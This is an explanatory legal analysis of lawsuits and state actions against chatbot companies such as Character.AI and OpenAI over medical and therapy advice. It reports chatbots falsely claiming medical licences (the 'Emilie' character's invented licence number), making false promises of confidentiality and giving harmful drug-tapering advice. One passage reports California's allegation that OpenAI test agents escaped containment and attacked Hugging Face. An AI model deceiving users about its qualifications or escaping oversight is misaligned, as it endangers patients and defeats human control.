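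California prohibits anyone without the right licence from diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a physical or mental condition. Injured people have two main ways to use a law like this:

- Under negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to someone the law was meant to protect.
- Under California's Unfair Competition Law, people can sue over any "unlawful" business practice, but they must have lost money or property. They can usually win only their money back and an order to stop the practice.

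Scott Winters, from Florida, uses both approaches in a suit filed in July 2026. His negligence per se claim treats ChatGPT's advice as unlicensed practice, according to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. He also alleges that ChatGPT's disclaimers "faded" as he kept using it. If so, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on warnings he saw at the start. FindLaw reports that his other claims include product liability and invasion of privacy. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unidentified employees and investors as defendants.

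OpenAI responded that ChatGPT isn't designed to replace a healthcare provider, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). This would be a strong answer to an accusation that OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as a doctor, but it is a weaker answer to the unlicensed practice claim, because intending only to give information doesn't excuse a person who prescribes drugs without a licence.

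Other plaintiffs make similar allegations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a May 2026 suit by Sam Nelson's family, who allege that ChatGPT suggested increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs, and that its dosing recommendations were unlicensed medical practice. In late October, a woman's parents sued after she died of epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT had planned how she should reduce her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Stephanie Gray, whose son Austin Gordon died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT became "an unlicensed therapist" in a complaint quoted by CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

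The cases about medication fit most easily under a licensing law, because choosing a drug and a dose is close to prescribing. It is less clear that ChatGPT practises psychology when it comforts someone or suggests a breathing exercise, because friends and self-help books do the same.

Proving unlicensed practice may not be enough to win, either. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence wasn't itself evidence of negligence, and that she had to show that unskilful treatment had injured her. New York later changed its rule, and California allows a presumption of negligence in some circumstances, but a user who sues over ChatGPT's advice still has to show that the advice caused the harm.

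Many of the California suits are now before one court. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered them coordinated so that one judge can handle their shared issues. The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Gray's suit, and Winters's has since been added. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three more to follow, all announced on 16 October. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them psychosis.

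None of the coordinated cases seems to have produced a ruling on whether a chatbot's advice counts as unlicensed therapy. Such a ruling would matter especially for general-purpose chatbots, because their advertising makes few claims that users could sue over.

### "I am a licensed psychologist" in court

Suppose an adult pays $15 a month for the example app. After four months she asks the chatbot whether it is qualified to help with depression, and it replies, "I am a licensed psychologist." She believes it and cancels an appointment with a real psychologist, and her depression gets worse. The company has had no earlier reports of the chatbot claiming a licence.

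| | Fraud | A consumer statute like Florida's |
|---|---|---|
| False statement? | Yes | Yes |
| Must somebody at the company have known? | Yes, or have been reckless, and nobody was | No |
| Who must the statement mislead? | This user, whose reliance must be justified | A reasonable consumer in her position, and she must have been harmed by it |
| What could she recover? | Losses from her worsened depression, and perhaps punitive damages | Probably no more than the $60 she paid |
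| Likely result | The company wins | She has a good chance |

She could still lose under the consumer statute. The company would argue that nobody could reasonably think an app with "AI" in its advertising was a licensed psychologist. She could answer that she thought a human professional was supervising the chat or had taken over. The company might also argue that she paid for the app before the chatbot made the claim, but that argument would be weaker if she renewed her subscription afterward.

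Her fraud claim would be stronger if 200 users had already reported the same false statement and the company's managers had read the reports but done nothing. She could then argue that the company knowingly let the chatbot deceive her. For both fraud and negligence, she would still have to prove that seeing the psychologist would probably have prevented her decline.

A $60 claim is rarely worth bringing alone. If 10,000 subscribers could sue together, the company might have to repay $600,000, but the subscribers would need to show that they had encountered essentially the same deception. The chatbot may have told only a few of them that it was licensed, and in different words each time. The company's slogan, "Your AI therapist", would be a better basis for a class action because every customer who saw it read the same words.

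## State lawsuits against chatbot companies, 2025 to 2026

A subscriber who lost $60 because of a chatbot's false claim has little reason to sue, but a state can sue without finding a subscriber who lost money. Since August 2025, state officials have investigated or sued Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, mostly under consumer protection and licensing laws that predate chatbots. Pennsylvania's lawsuit is mainly about a chatbot posing as a clinician. The other lawsuits allege a wide range of harms, including harm from health advice.

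### Texas and Kentucky

On 18 August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio had engaged in deceptive practices and misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools. Two months earlier, the Consumer Federation of America had sent every state attorney general its tests of therapist characters on both platforms. Paxton raised similar concerns, saying that chatbots invented qualifications and promised confidentiality, while their terms let the companies log conversations and use them for advertising. He sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are binding requests for documents and answers.

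Texas could have some trouble showing "marketing" because neither company seems to have advertised itself as a therapy service. The claims were in the names and taglines users gave to characters, and in replies the companies' models generated. Texas would have to argue that listing a character called "Psychologist" in search results counts as marketing it. This argument is reasonable because the listing is how the platform offers the character to someone looking for help.

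Meta answered that it labels its characters as AI and tells users that they aren't licensed professionals. Character.AI said that its users create the characters, and that a notice in every chat tells people to treat what a character says as fiction. It said it adds another warning when a character's name includes a word such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor".

In January 2026 Kentucky apparently became the first state to sue a chatbot company over harm to its users. Its lawsuit accuses Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, according to Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes the suit as a case under state consumer law.

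Kentucky can win without proving that a child mistook a character for a psychologist, because its consumer protection statute covers unfair conduct as well as deception. But the statute defines "unfair" as unconscionable, which is harder to prove than unfairness under the FTC's test. Character.AI had also banned minors from its chatbots in autumn 2025, which weakens the case for an urgent court order. The company could still owe penalties for earlier conduct.

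### The conversation with "Emilie"

Pennsylvania used its licensing law. In February 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro announced a process for reporting chatbots that might be practising without a licence, and the Pennsylvania Department of State, which oversees the licensing boards, set up a 12-member task force to review them. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* describes the May 2026 lawsuit as the first enforcement action from that work.

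The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if Emilie could assess whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

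The chatbot then claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration as a psychiatrist with Britain's General Medical Council. Those credentials wouldn't entitle anyone to practise in Pennsylvania, so the investigator asked whether it was licensed there. The chatbot said it was, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave the licence number PS306189. The department says this isn't a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

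Pennsylvania's test was better than the Consumer Federation's, in which the tester had prompted the claim. The state's investigator asked an open question that a careful patient ought to ask. Still, it was a single conversation. The state's announcement alleges that other characters also claimed to be licensed, but the petition gives details only for Emilie.

Emilie had about 45,500 interactions by 17 April 2026, roughly a thousandth of the 46 million that the Consumer Federation reported for the character "Therapist". The state may have had a legal reason to pick a less popular character. The State Board of Medicine, which brought the case, licenses doctors, including psychiatrists. A chatbot claiming to be a psychologist or a counsellor would fall under a different board and statute.

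### Can software practise medicine?

Pennsylvania makes one claim, under its Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone who isn't a medical doctor to do any of the following:

- practise medicine
- purport to practise it
- use a title such as "physician" to hold themselves out as authorised to practise
- hold themselves out as authorised in any other way

Another section of the statute forbids attempting to offer to practise without a licence. PPC Land's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI for AI bot posing as licensed psychiatrist* calls the lawsuit the first known case of a state medical board using such a statute against an AI platform.

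The rules on holding out fit best, because the claimed title and invented licence number are direct evidence of it. The invitation to book an assessment also looks like an offer to practise. The state would have difficulty proving actual practice because, in the department's account, Emilie didn't diagnose or prescribe anything.

It is harder to say who held themselves out as a doctor. The state alleges that Character Technologies broke the law "by allowing" a character to present itself as a licensed doctor, but the sections it cites don't mention allowing someone else to do so, and the company never called itself a doctor. The state can reply that the company's own model wrote the false claims and that there was no other practitioner to hold responsible. A court might accept that but still hesitate, because unlicensed practice can also be a crime in Pennsylvania, and courts tend to read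 criminal statutes narrowly.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in legal software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that completed legal forms from a user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature quickly changed the statute to allow such programs if they carried a clear statement that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. In 2007 another federal appeals court held that the operator of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence. The site had advertised its expertise, and its software gave customers individual advice.

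A court could therefore find unlicensed practice even if no human gave the advice. Pennsylvania's evidence is stronger than the evidence in those cases in one respect, because the chatbot invented a licence and neither legal program did. But it is weaker in another, because the makers of the legal programs had decided in advance how their software would respond.

### Fiction, disclaimers and the injunction

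Character Technologies didn't respond to an inquiry about the lawsuit on the Monday after the state filed it, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. It will probably repeat its defence from the Texas inquiry, that its characters are fiction written by users and carry disclaimers. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie. An actor who plays a doctor isn't practising medicine, and "You are her patient" also reads like an instruction for a game.

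The defence is weaker once a user asks about real credentials. Character.AI could interrupt the role-play at that point to tell the user that no doctor is present, and a user who wants the story to continue would lose very little.

Disclaimers may also help a company less under licensing law than under consumer law. The Medical Practice Act doesn't require the state to show that anyone believed Emilie or that any person was "individually injured". The company's best argument is that a chatbot doesn't hold itself out as a doctor if everyone understands its words as fiction. To test that argument, a court would need to compare the on-screen notice with the chatbot's claim that it held a Pennsylvania licence. Section 230 might protect the company from liability for the description the user wrote, but probably not for the model's replies.

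The petition asks for an order to stop the conduct but doesn't seek money. The state also announced that it wanted a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Pennsylvania courts normally grant one only to prevent immediate and irreparable harm, but they have long treated conduct the legislature has outlawed as harmful to the public in itself. If the state proves unlawful practice, the Act requires the court to forbid it until the defendant gets a licence. A software company can't get a medical licence, so the ban would effectively be permanent. The court appears not to have ruled on an injunction by early December 2026.

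The effect of an injunction would depend largely on its wording. Character.AI hosts more than 18 million characters, but the company could check their replies for claims to hold a medical licence. Shapiro's administration also wants to stop the characters from "providing medical advice", which would be much harder to define. An order that broad could affect a character that tells someone with a cold to rest, and the company would have a stronger free speech objection to it.

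### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four are under the state's consumer protection statute, and the others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Most of the complaint concerns children, violence, addiction and the company's management, and a small part deals with health advice.

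According to Florida, OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a viable way to manage healthcare, and other advertisements showed it creating self-care plans. The state alleges that this marketing led users to believe ChatGPT could diagnose illness and didn't disclose that the chatbot could be wrong. It also cites the death of Sam Nelson, alleging that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with an anti-anxiety drug.

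OpenAI can point to the notice in ChatGPT warning users that the chatbot makes mistakes. But the FTC expects a disclaimer to appear close to the claim it qualifies, and Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. A warning in the chat window may therefore come too late to correct an advertisement.

Florida overstates some of its evidence about health:

- It says that AI misdiagnosed ordinary people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves. In the study it cites, the models identified the relevant condition in about 95% of cases when researchers gave them the full details. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. The failure was mostly in the exchange between person and chatbot. That still matters to a consumer, but it isn't the same as a model that can't diagnose.
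- It says that about half of users have turned to AI for psychological support in the past year. The survey behind this figure covered people who had a mental health condition and already used chatbots. KFF's national survey suggests a figure closer to a third of chatbot users, and it asked about any mental health information or advice.

The allegations about safety are more developed. OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", and one of its posts stated that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida alleges that the company knew otherwise. It claims, for example, that OpenAI spent one week on a safety evaluation of GPT-4o that needed months, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Much of this comes from press reports, so the state would need documents or witnesses to prove it at trial.

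A court might well dismiss the "core to our mission" safety statement as an aspiration. The statement about teenagers is more specific and easier to test because it describes how ChatGPT behaves by default, and a parent might rely on it when deciding whether to allow the product. Florida alleges that parental controls worked only if a family chose to link its accounts, and that the free version didn't check ages. If the state can prove those facts, its case will be stronger than one based on the word "safe" alone.

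Florida's fraud claim is weakened by its allegation that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, because "should have known" describes carelessness and fraud requires knowledge or recklessness. Showing that OpenAI should have known is enough for civil penalties under Florida's consumer statute, which allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 of those children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

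In one of the less prominent allegations, Florida argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely represents that it has human characteristics. This claim is weak for adults, since few of them think a pronoun proves they are talking to a person. But the allegation could matter a great deal to therapy chatbots. If a court accepted that ChatGPT's way of talking is a representation by OpenAI, it could hardly deny that a chatbot's statement "I am a licensed psychologist" is a representation by the chatbot's company.

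After Florida sued, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, according to KAFE's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The company said it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards and that its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen in two criminal cases to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals.

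### Eight states in one day

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

Iowa's lawsuit is the most closely related to therapy. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide while pretending to be compassionate (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, and relies partly on earlier lawsuits by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Those earlier lawsuits show that OpenAI had notice of the accusations, but they don't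 prove that the accusations are true.

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. A therapist who did that to a suicidal teenager could lose their licence. But Arizona doesn't need to show that ChatGPT is a therapist, because it presents the lawsuit as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*).

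Idaho and Nebraska already had chatbot laws, but these don't take effect until July 2027 and contain only a narrow rule on mental health claims. The two states avoided both problems by suing under their general consumer protection laws. Their cases would also be more likely to survive if Congress overrode state AI laws.

Penalties differ between the eight states. Iowa can seek up to $40,000 per violation, and Arizona up to $10,000 per wilful violation. In Arizona, as in Florida, a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unlawful. The states can argue that OpenAI had been warned. A bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to it and other AI companies in December 2025 to demand stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

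OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It said ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, users under 18 need a parent's permission, and its version for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm and eating disorders. It also said nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The company wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

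Those figures are evidence against a claim that ChatGPT harms most teenagers, but they provide little information about the ones the states are worried about. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also talk to it about suicide, and an average of 15 minutes could include a small group who spend hours on it.

The states also have political reasons to sue. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety that covered nearly every state, so attorneys general know that a large technology company may pay. At the press conference announcing the lawsuits, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The remark could suggest that OpenAI knows its products cause harm, but OpenAI could also cite it as evidence that its chief executive speaks openly about the risks.

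### California and promises about testing

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its testing of AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public by assuring them that it tested such models under strict control.

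The case is relevant here because California objects to assurances about the company's internal practices, whereas Florida and Arizona object to assurances about the product. A therapy app's maker gives assurances about its internal practices when it writes that "clinicians review our conversations" or that "we test every update for safety". If nobody does the reviewing or testing, the statement is false even if the chatbot works well. A state could find that easier to prove than the falsity of a claim about depression, because it could ask for the review records.

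### Licensing law and consumer law compared

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act controls who may practise medicine or claim to be authorised to do so. Florida's consumer statute covers what a company told people and whether it treated them fairly.

| | Pennsylvania's licensing claim | Florida's deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | Someone without a licence practised medicine or held themselves out as authorised to | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
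| Must the company have known? | The Act doesn't mention knowledge | Only for civil penalties, and "should have known" is enough |
| Does good advice help the company? | No | Yes, if it makes the company's claims true |
| Does a disclaimer help? | Perhaps, if it shows that nobody was holding themselves out as a doctor | Yes, if people see it and it doesn't contradict the main message |
| What the state can get | An order to stop | An order to stop, penalties, and money for consumers |

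The licensing claim is simpler and suits a chatbot that invents credentials, but it does little about one that gives a depressed teenager terrible advice without claiming to be qualified. A state could argue that the advice itself is unlicensed practice, but it would then have to explain why a chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor isn't also practising without a licence.

Consumer law can cover a product that nobody sold as therapy, because the state chooses which statement to challenge. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool is a good defense against the charge that it advertised a therapist, but not against the charge that it promised parents a safe product. People in distress use general-purpose chatbots even when the maker doesn't invite them to, so a chatbot's safety depends partly on how it responds to suicidal users.

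The states will still have to establish what "safe" means to a reasonable consumer. People call cars safe although they know some drivers die in them. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it could be involved in some terrible cases even if it helped most people in crisis. The individual tragedies in the complaints don't show how often its safeguards fail. OpenAI's logs and internal tests might, and the states can demand them as the lawsuits proceed. The companies' strongest defence would be a low failure rate published before anyone sued.

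If the maker of the example app replaced all five of its statements with "a safe space to talk, day or night," a licensing board would have nothing in the advertising to object to. An attorney general could still ask what the company had done to make the app safe, and whether it had ever tested what the chatbot tells a suicidal user.

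## How developers have responded to liability

Since late 2024, developers have changed labels, added warnings, altered models, blocked users and closed down. A company that replaces "your AI therapist" with "a safe space to talk" may leave the chatbot itself unchanged. Developers were mostly responding to legal threats. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets and attorneys general's announcements, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Bad publicity usually accompanied the legal threats, so it is hard to tell which prompted a company to act.

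### From therapy to wellbeing

Earkick makes a chatbot that looks like a cartoon panda. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday that the company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist, but adopted the word after users began writing it in reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. In late September 2025, about two months after the Illinois ban took effect, Earkick's website replaced "Your empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care". The Associated Press did not report any change to the panda itself. Earkick also kept serving users in Illinois, where Stephan called the law "very muddy".

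A therapeutic claim brings in people who type "therapist" into an app store, and a company that stops using the word may lose them to a competitor that keeps it.

Slingshot AI went further in relabelling its product but didn't finish. Its *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) announced the chatbot that July. In November, in slides for the FDA's advisory committee, the company described Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. The slides included a notice from its website stating that Ash "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders". But the June 2026 app-store listing reproduced in AppFollow's *Ash* still has the title "AI for Mental Health" and offers support for anxiety. The company had also studied the chatbot in adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, which fits poorly with the notice.

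A company that drops the word "therapy" can still make claims that need evidence. Ash's App Store listing in 2026 reported that 91% of people who talked to it a few times a week or more "made progress or met goals they set for themselves". People who get nothing from an app tend to stop using it, so the figure leaves out many of the people Ash didn't help. If 200 of every 1,000 people who downloaded Ash became frequent users, and 182 of them made progress, the listing could report 91% even if nobody else benefited. The rate among everyone who downloaded the app would be about 18%.

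### Warnings and usage policies

Character.AI lengthened its notices in December 2024. The changes included the extra warning on doctor and therapist characters and a reminder after an hour to take a break, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company was still relying on its notices in May 2026, when it told Bloomberg Government that there were "prominent disclaimers in every chat".

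In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested how these warnings worked in practice. Posing as an adult with depression who was unhappy with Prozac, they held one conversation with each of five popular characters, four therapists and a psychiatrist. A notice at the start read "This is not a real person or licensed professional", but it disappeared once the user began typing. Only the notice to treat everything as fiction stayed on screen. One character's description called it "a licensed therapist", and the psychiatrist's description offered a diagnosis.

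All five characters promised confidentiality when the user asked about it, the same false promise that the Consumer Federation of America had documented seven months earlier. Two eventually supported the user in tapering off antidepressants and supplied personal plans, and one of these told the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. The scenario invited such bad advice, and five conversations are too few to estimate how often it occurs. But the company had evidently added warnings without fixing the replies that made them necessary.

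On 29 October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies, which forbid customers to use its products for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, but Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The policy could help OpenAI argue that a user who sought treatment from ChatGPT broke its rules, but it doesn't make that user any safer.

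### Changes to the products

OpenAI had announced changes to the model itself two days earlier. It said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and estimated that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. OpenAI decided what counted as satisfactory and graded the replies itself, but Transluce's later audit also found that newer models did better in obvious crises. The first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, had been filed that August, so the company may have been responding to liability, though the timing fits a response to bad publicity equally well.

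Meta also changed what its chatbot does, though to a smaller extent, by scripting a reply in which a character says it isn't licensed when a user asks about its credentials.

Character.AI's biggest changes affected teenagers. By December 2024 it had built a separate model for them, meant to steer away from sensitive or suggestive content, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company went further in October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. This is the clearest case of legal pressure changing who could use a product, and the company lost users as a result.

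The evidence for adults is thinner. In June 2025 the most popular therapist character had 46 million interactions, but the most popular one Hengesbach and Winters found in January 2026 had 7.3 million. Character.AI may have removed the earlier character, hidden it from searches or changed how it counts interactions. In October 2026 a journalist tried to reproduce the replies about self-harm and starvation alleged in Kentucky's lawsuit and couldn't (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). One person's failure to reproduce them is weak evidence that the chatbots no longer give such replies, particularly when the original conversations were long.

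Slingshot's slides also show design choices that fit its new label. Ash is meant to discourage endless conversations. When a user writes at 3am that they are tired but enjoying the chat, it suggests going to bed. It answers "I'm not a therapist!" when asked whether it can act like one. When a user who has lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago, Ash first asks about their safety, while an unnamed general-purpose chatbot gives the building's height. Slingshot chose these examples, so they show how it wants Ash to respond but not how often Ash does so.

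### Leaving a market

Slingshot didn't trust the new label to protect it everywhere, and in August 2025 it blocked people in Illinois from creating profiles. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) noted that meditation apps such as Calm were not banned, and that Ash already carried a disclaimer that it didn't replace a professional. AEI, a think tank, quotes the message Illinois users saw: "In the meantime, we've decided not to operate in Illinois." A later message asked users to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" that left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm".

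Companies lose little revenue by blocking states with bans as long as those states are small. The five states that ban the service hold about 19 million people, or 6% of the US population. A cautious company that relied on Ruder's list of seven would also block Colorado and Tennessee, bringing the blocked share to about 9%, although neither state forbids the sale of such a chatbot. A ban in California alone would have cut off more people than blocking all seven. An app like Ash, which was free to download, would have lost almost no revenue at first.

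Slingshot withdrew Ash from the United Kingdom in January 2026, six months after launching it there. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, explains that British regulators leave little room for products to avoid device rules by claiming to be for wellness. Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health quotes Slingshot's chief executive as telling users that "there isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". Slingshot could arguably have marketed Ash as a treatment, since Britain lets makers register many therapy apps themselves as low-risk devices. But it would have had to declare a medical purpose, which would have undermined what it was telling the FDA.

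*Generic AI or Nothing*, one of the few studies of what happens when a company withdraws, surveyed 393 British adults who had used the app in the 90 days before it closed. Asked about their main source of support since then, 27% named general-purpose AI, 26% said they had none and 13% said they had moved to professional care. Sixty percent said their access to support had worsened.

These figures are evidence against the hope that a ban sends people to therapists, but they don't show that anyone's mental health declined. The survey had no comparison group, and some of the 13% might have found a professional anyway. People who missed the app may also have been more likely to respond, and Coder attributes the figures to Slingshot, which has an obvious interest in them.

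Yara, a smaller company, closed in November 2025. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood said it had less than $1 million in funding and users in the "low thousands" (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). After Illinois passed its law, the team gave the chatbot two modes, one for emotional support and one for directing people in trouble to human help as quickly as possible. Braidwood said the law also made fundraising harder, because the company would have had to prove "that we weren't going to just sleepwalk into liability".

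Liability was only one reason Yara closed. The company had run out of money in July, before the ban, and Braidwood was reluctant to pitch an interested investor because he worried about safety. Although nothing alarming had happened on Yara, OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT finally prompted the closure. Yara's closing notice listed crisis lines and linked to conversation templates that Braidwood had published for people who would use other chatbots anyway.

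### What a penalty is worth

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that potential offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment, discounted by the chance of escaping it. For a chatbot company, the expected penalty is p × n × s, where p is the chance of enforcement, n is the number of violations and s is the penalty for each.

Suppose a company has 20,000 subscribers in Illinois who each pay $60 a year, for a total of $1.2 million. It estimates a 30% chance of enforcement. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. The last row of the table instead applies New York's law on companion chatbots, which Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* describes as allowing penalties of $15,000 a day.

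| What counts as a violation | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 30% | Chance of enforcement at which the expected penalty equals revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | $10,000 | $3,000 | None, since even certain enforcement costs under 1% of revenue |
| Each user | $200 million | $60 million | 0.6% |
| Each day for a year, at New York's rate | $5.5 million | $1.6 million | 22% |

With a 30% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty equals the company's revenue at 400 violations, or one for every 50 users. But the company should compare the penalty with its profit. If it keeps 20% of its revenue, the expected penalty equals its profit at only 80 violations.

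Illinois has some choice in how to count offences, because the Act bans both advertising therapy and providing it. An advertisement is easy to count as one offence. Providing therapy to 20,000 people looks more like 20,000 offences, although a court might well reject the resulting $200 million penalty as unconstitutionally excessive for a company of this size. New York's daily rate avoids this problem but is crude, because a company with ten users faces the same maximum as one with ten million.

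A huge penalty also deters less than its size suggests. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. If the company in the example has $2 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from any larger fine is $600,000, or half a year's revenue.

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, but lawsuits were only part of the reason. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first and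 potential liabilities second. The company admitted that its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from seeking an order against unlawful conduct, but a state that wins a penalty has to wait with the other creditors to be paid. Bankruptcy also makes users' conversations an asset that can be sold. Two days after Character.AI's filing, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office raised concerns about users' privacy in any sale (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November the Consumer Federation warned the bankruptcy judge that chats with therapist characters could end up with advertising companies and data brokers (Rijo, *What the therapist bot heard*, 2026).

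The example's 30% chance of a penalty is probably too high for now, since neither Illinois nor Nevada seems to have penalised a chatbot company. But if each user counts as a violation, even a 1% chance gives an expected penalty of $2 million, more than the company's revenue. The law may also affect a founder who needs investors long before any official makes contact, as it affected Braidwood.

### Companies that say nothing

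If the law punishes only claims, a company can avoid any penalty by making none. People may still use the product for therapy, and the company has no legal reason to make it safer. It may even have a reason not to run a trial, because publishing a good result would count as a claim.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a four-week diary study to follow 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. They argue that gaps in care have turned these chatbots into mental health infrastructure that nobody designed or governs as such. Coder's slides describe the vendor of a chatbot that isn't marketed as a clinical tool as "often protected" from liability, while specialised developers pay for clinical testing and may still have to withdraw.

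The usual reply is that a company can't escape product liability by keeping quiet. A design can be defective regardless of how the product was advertised, and the *Garcia* ruling let a design-defect claim go forward. If an otherwise silent company assures parents that its product is safe, a state can sue over that statement, as several have sued OpenAI.

Lazzaro reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and said the teenager had misused ChatGPT. Product liability law commonly expects makers to guard against misuse they can foresee. OpenAI counts more than a million users a week expressing suicidal thoughts, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. Sam Altman made a similar point in October 2025 when he wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people", although he was explaining why most adults should have more freedom.

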